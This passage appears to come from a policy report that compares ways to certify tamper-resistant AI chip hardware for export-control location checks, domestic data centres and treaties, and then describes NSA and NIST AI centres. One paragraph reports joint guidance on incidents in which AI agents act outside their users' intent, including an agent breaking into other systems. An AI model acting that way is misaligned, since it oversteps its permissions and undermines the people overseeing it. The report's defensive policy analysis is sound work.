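There are at least four ways to certify this hardware. Under a Type 1 approach, one agency would examine a whole device against secret requirements. Under a CSfC approach, private laboratories would test commercial monitors against public profiles, and the operator would combine two monitors. A hybrid would reserve deep examination for a small common core (the guarantee processor, its update system and the circuit that compares results) and rely on public profiles and competing manufacturers for the network cards, sensors and other parts. Under a smart-card approach, independent laboratories would attack samples and score the effort the attacks required.

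No published study compares these options, so the ratings below are inferences from how each method has worked elsewhere.

| Option | Location checks for export control | Sensitive domestic data centres | International treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 style | Poor | Good where the operator is trusted | Poor |
| CSfC style | Fair | Good where the operator is trusted | Poor |
| Hybrid | Fair, but more than the job needs | Good, even for a company under suspicion | Best, if the parties build the core together |
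| Smart-card style | Best | Fair | Useful for testing, but not enough alone |

Smart-card methods suit location checks because the device mainly has to protect a key and answer a timed signal. The likely attacker is a smuggler who owns the chip. A laboratory could estimate the cost of extracting the key from the first chip and from each later one. If extraction cost $50,000 a chip, few smugglers would bother with a $30,000 chip unless buyers paid a very high premium. If it cost $500, the check would fail once one smuggler learned the technique. A state that wanted the chips badly enough might pay either price, so the exporter would still need some inspections.

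Type 1 is a poor fit for AI chips because the United States controls the export of Type 1 devices and tracks each one, while exporters want to sell AI chips abroad in large numbers. A scheme modeled on CSfC could combine two methods of locating a chip, but it would depend on the foreign buyer to install and maintain them. Foreign buyers might also prefer a European laboratory's report to an American agency's assurance. The worldwide agreement on Common Criteria certificates doesn't cover the deepest attack testing that smart cards receive, so governments would have to negotiate recognition of that testing separately.

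In a sensitive domestic data centre, whether either model would work depends on what the hardware is for. A contractor that runs AI models on classified data wants to keep spies out as much as the government does. NSA designed its methods for this situation, and they already cover the links between such sites. Smart-card testing would add some protection against a thief or a disloyal employee with access to the racks.

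If the government instead wants to check that a private company is obeying a limit on training, the company may be the attacker, and the case for NSA's methods weakens. Most commercial data centres also fall outside NSA's authority, which covers national security systems. A hybrid looks better because the company couldn't easily tamper with a deeply examined core and could choose among rival suppliers for everything else. The government could also accept a weaker enclosure than a treaty would need, because it can send inspectors without warning, demand documents and protect whistleblowers.

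Certification requirements would be most demanding under a treaty. The parties would have to design the core together, publish the reasons for each choice, and let each side run its own evaluation, as nuclear specialists do when they separate certification from authentication. Laboratories from rival countries could attack the same samples and compare their scores. A laboratory that found a weakness might be tempted to keep quiet so its own government could exploit it, but it would risk the other side having found it too.

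Even this would leave the enclosure as the weakest part. No one has yet shown that an enclosure can withstand tampering by a state with unlimited time and thousands of copies to practise on. Until someone does, the parties would do better to start with an agreement to report past use, backed by seals and visits, than with one that relies on the hardware to prevent forbidden use.

### What the new government centres do

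NSA and NIST both have experience of certification, and each has a centre for what it now calls "super intelligence", apparently a term for advanced AI in general. Neither centre appears to have a role in certifying chip hardware. NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center promotes secure use of AI in national security systems and by defence contractors. It aims to protect training data, models and the development process, and works with industry to find vulnerabilities. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the main US government contact for companies that want to test commercial AI systems or do joint research on them.

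Their recent work fits these descriptions. On 20 October, NSA (2026) announced joint guidance from both centres and other agencies on handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intent during training or evaluation. The guidance contains ten practices, including ways to detect and contain an agent that breaks into other systems. NIST is also seeking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI increases what people can do.

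Congress or the president could give either centre a larger role. NSA's centre would bring the agency's knowledge of how states attack hardware, but NSA's reputation makes foreign governments wary. NIST's centre would be easier for companies and allies to work with, but it currently works on AI systems, not tamper-resistant devices. The programme NIST runs with Canada to validate cryptographic modules under FIPS 140-3 is a closer match, since accredited laboratories already test the modules' physical protection.
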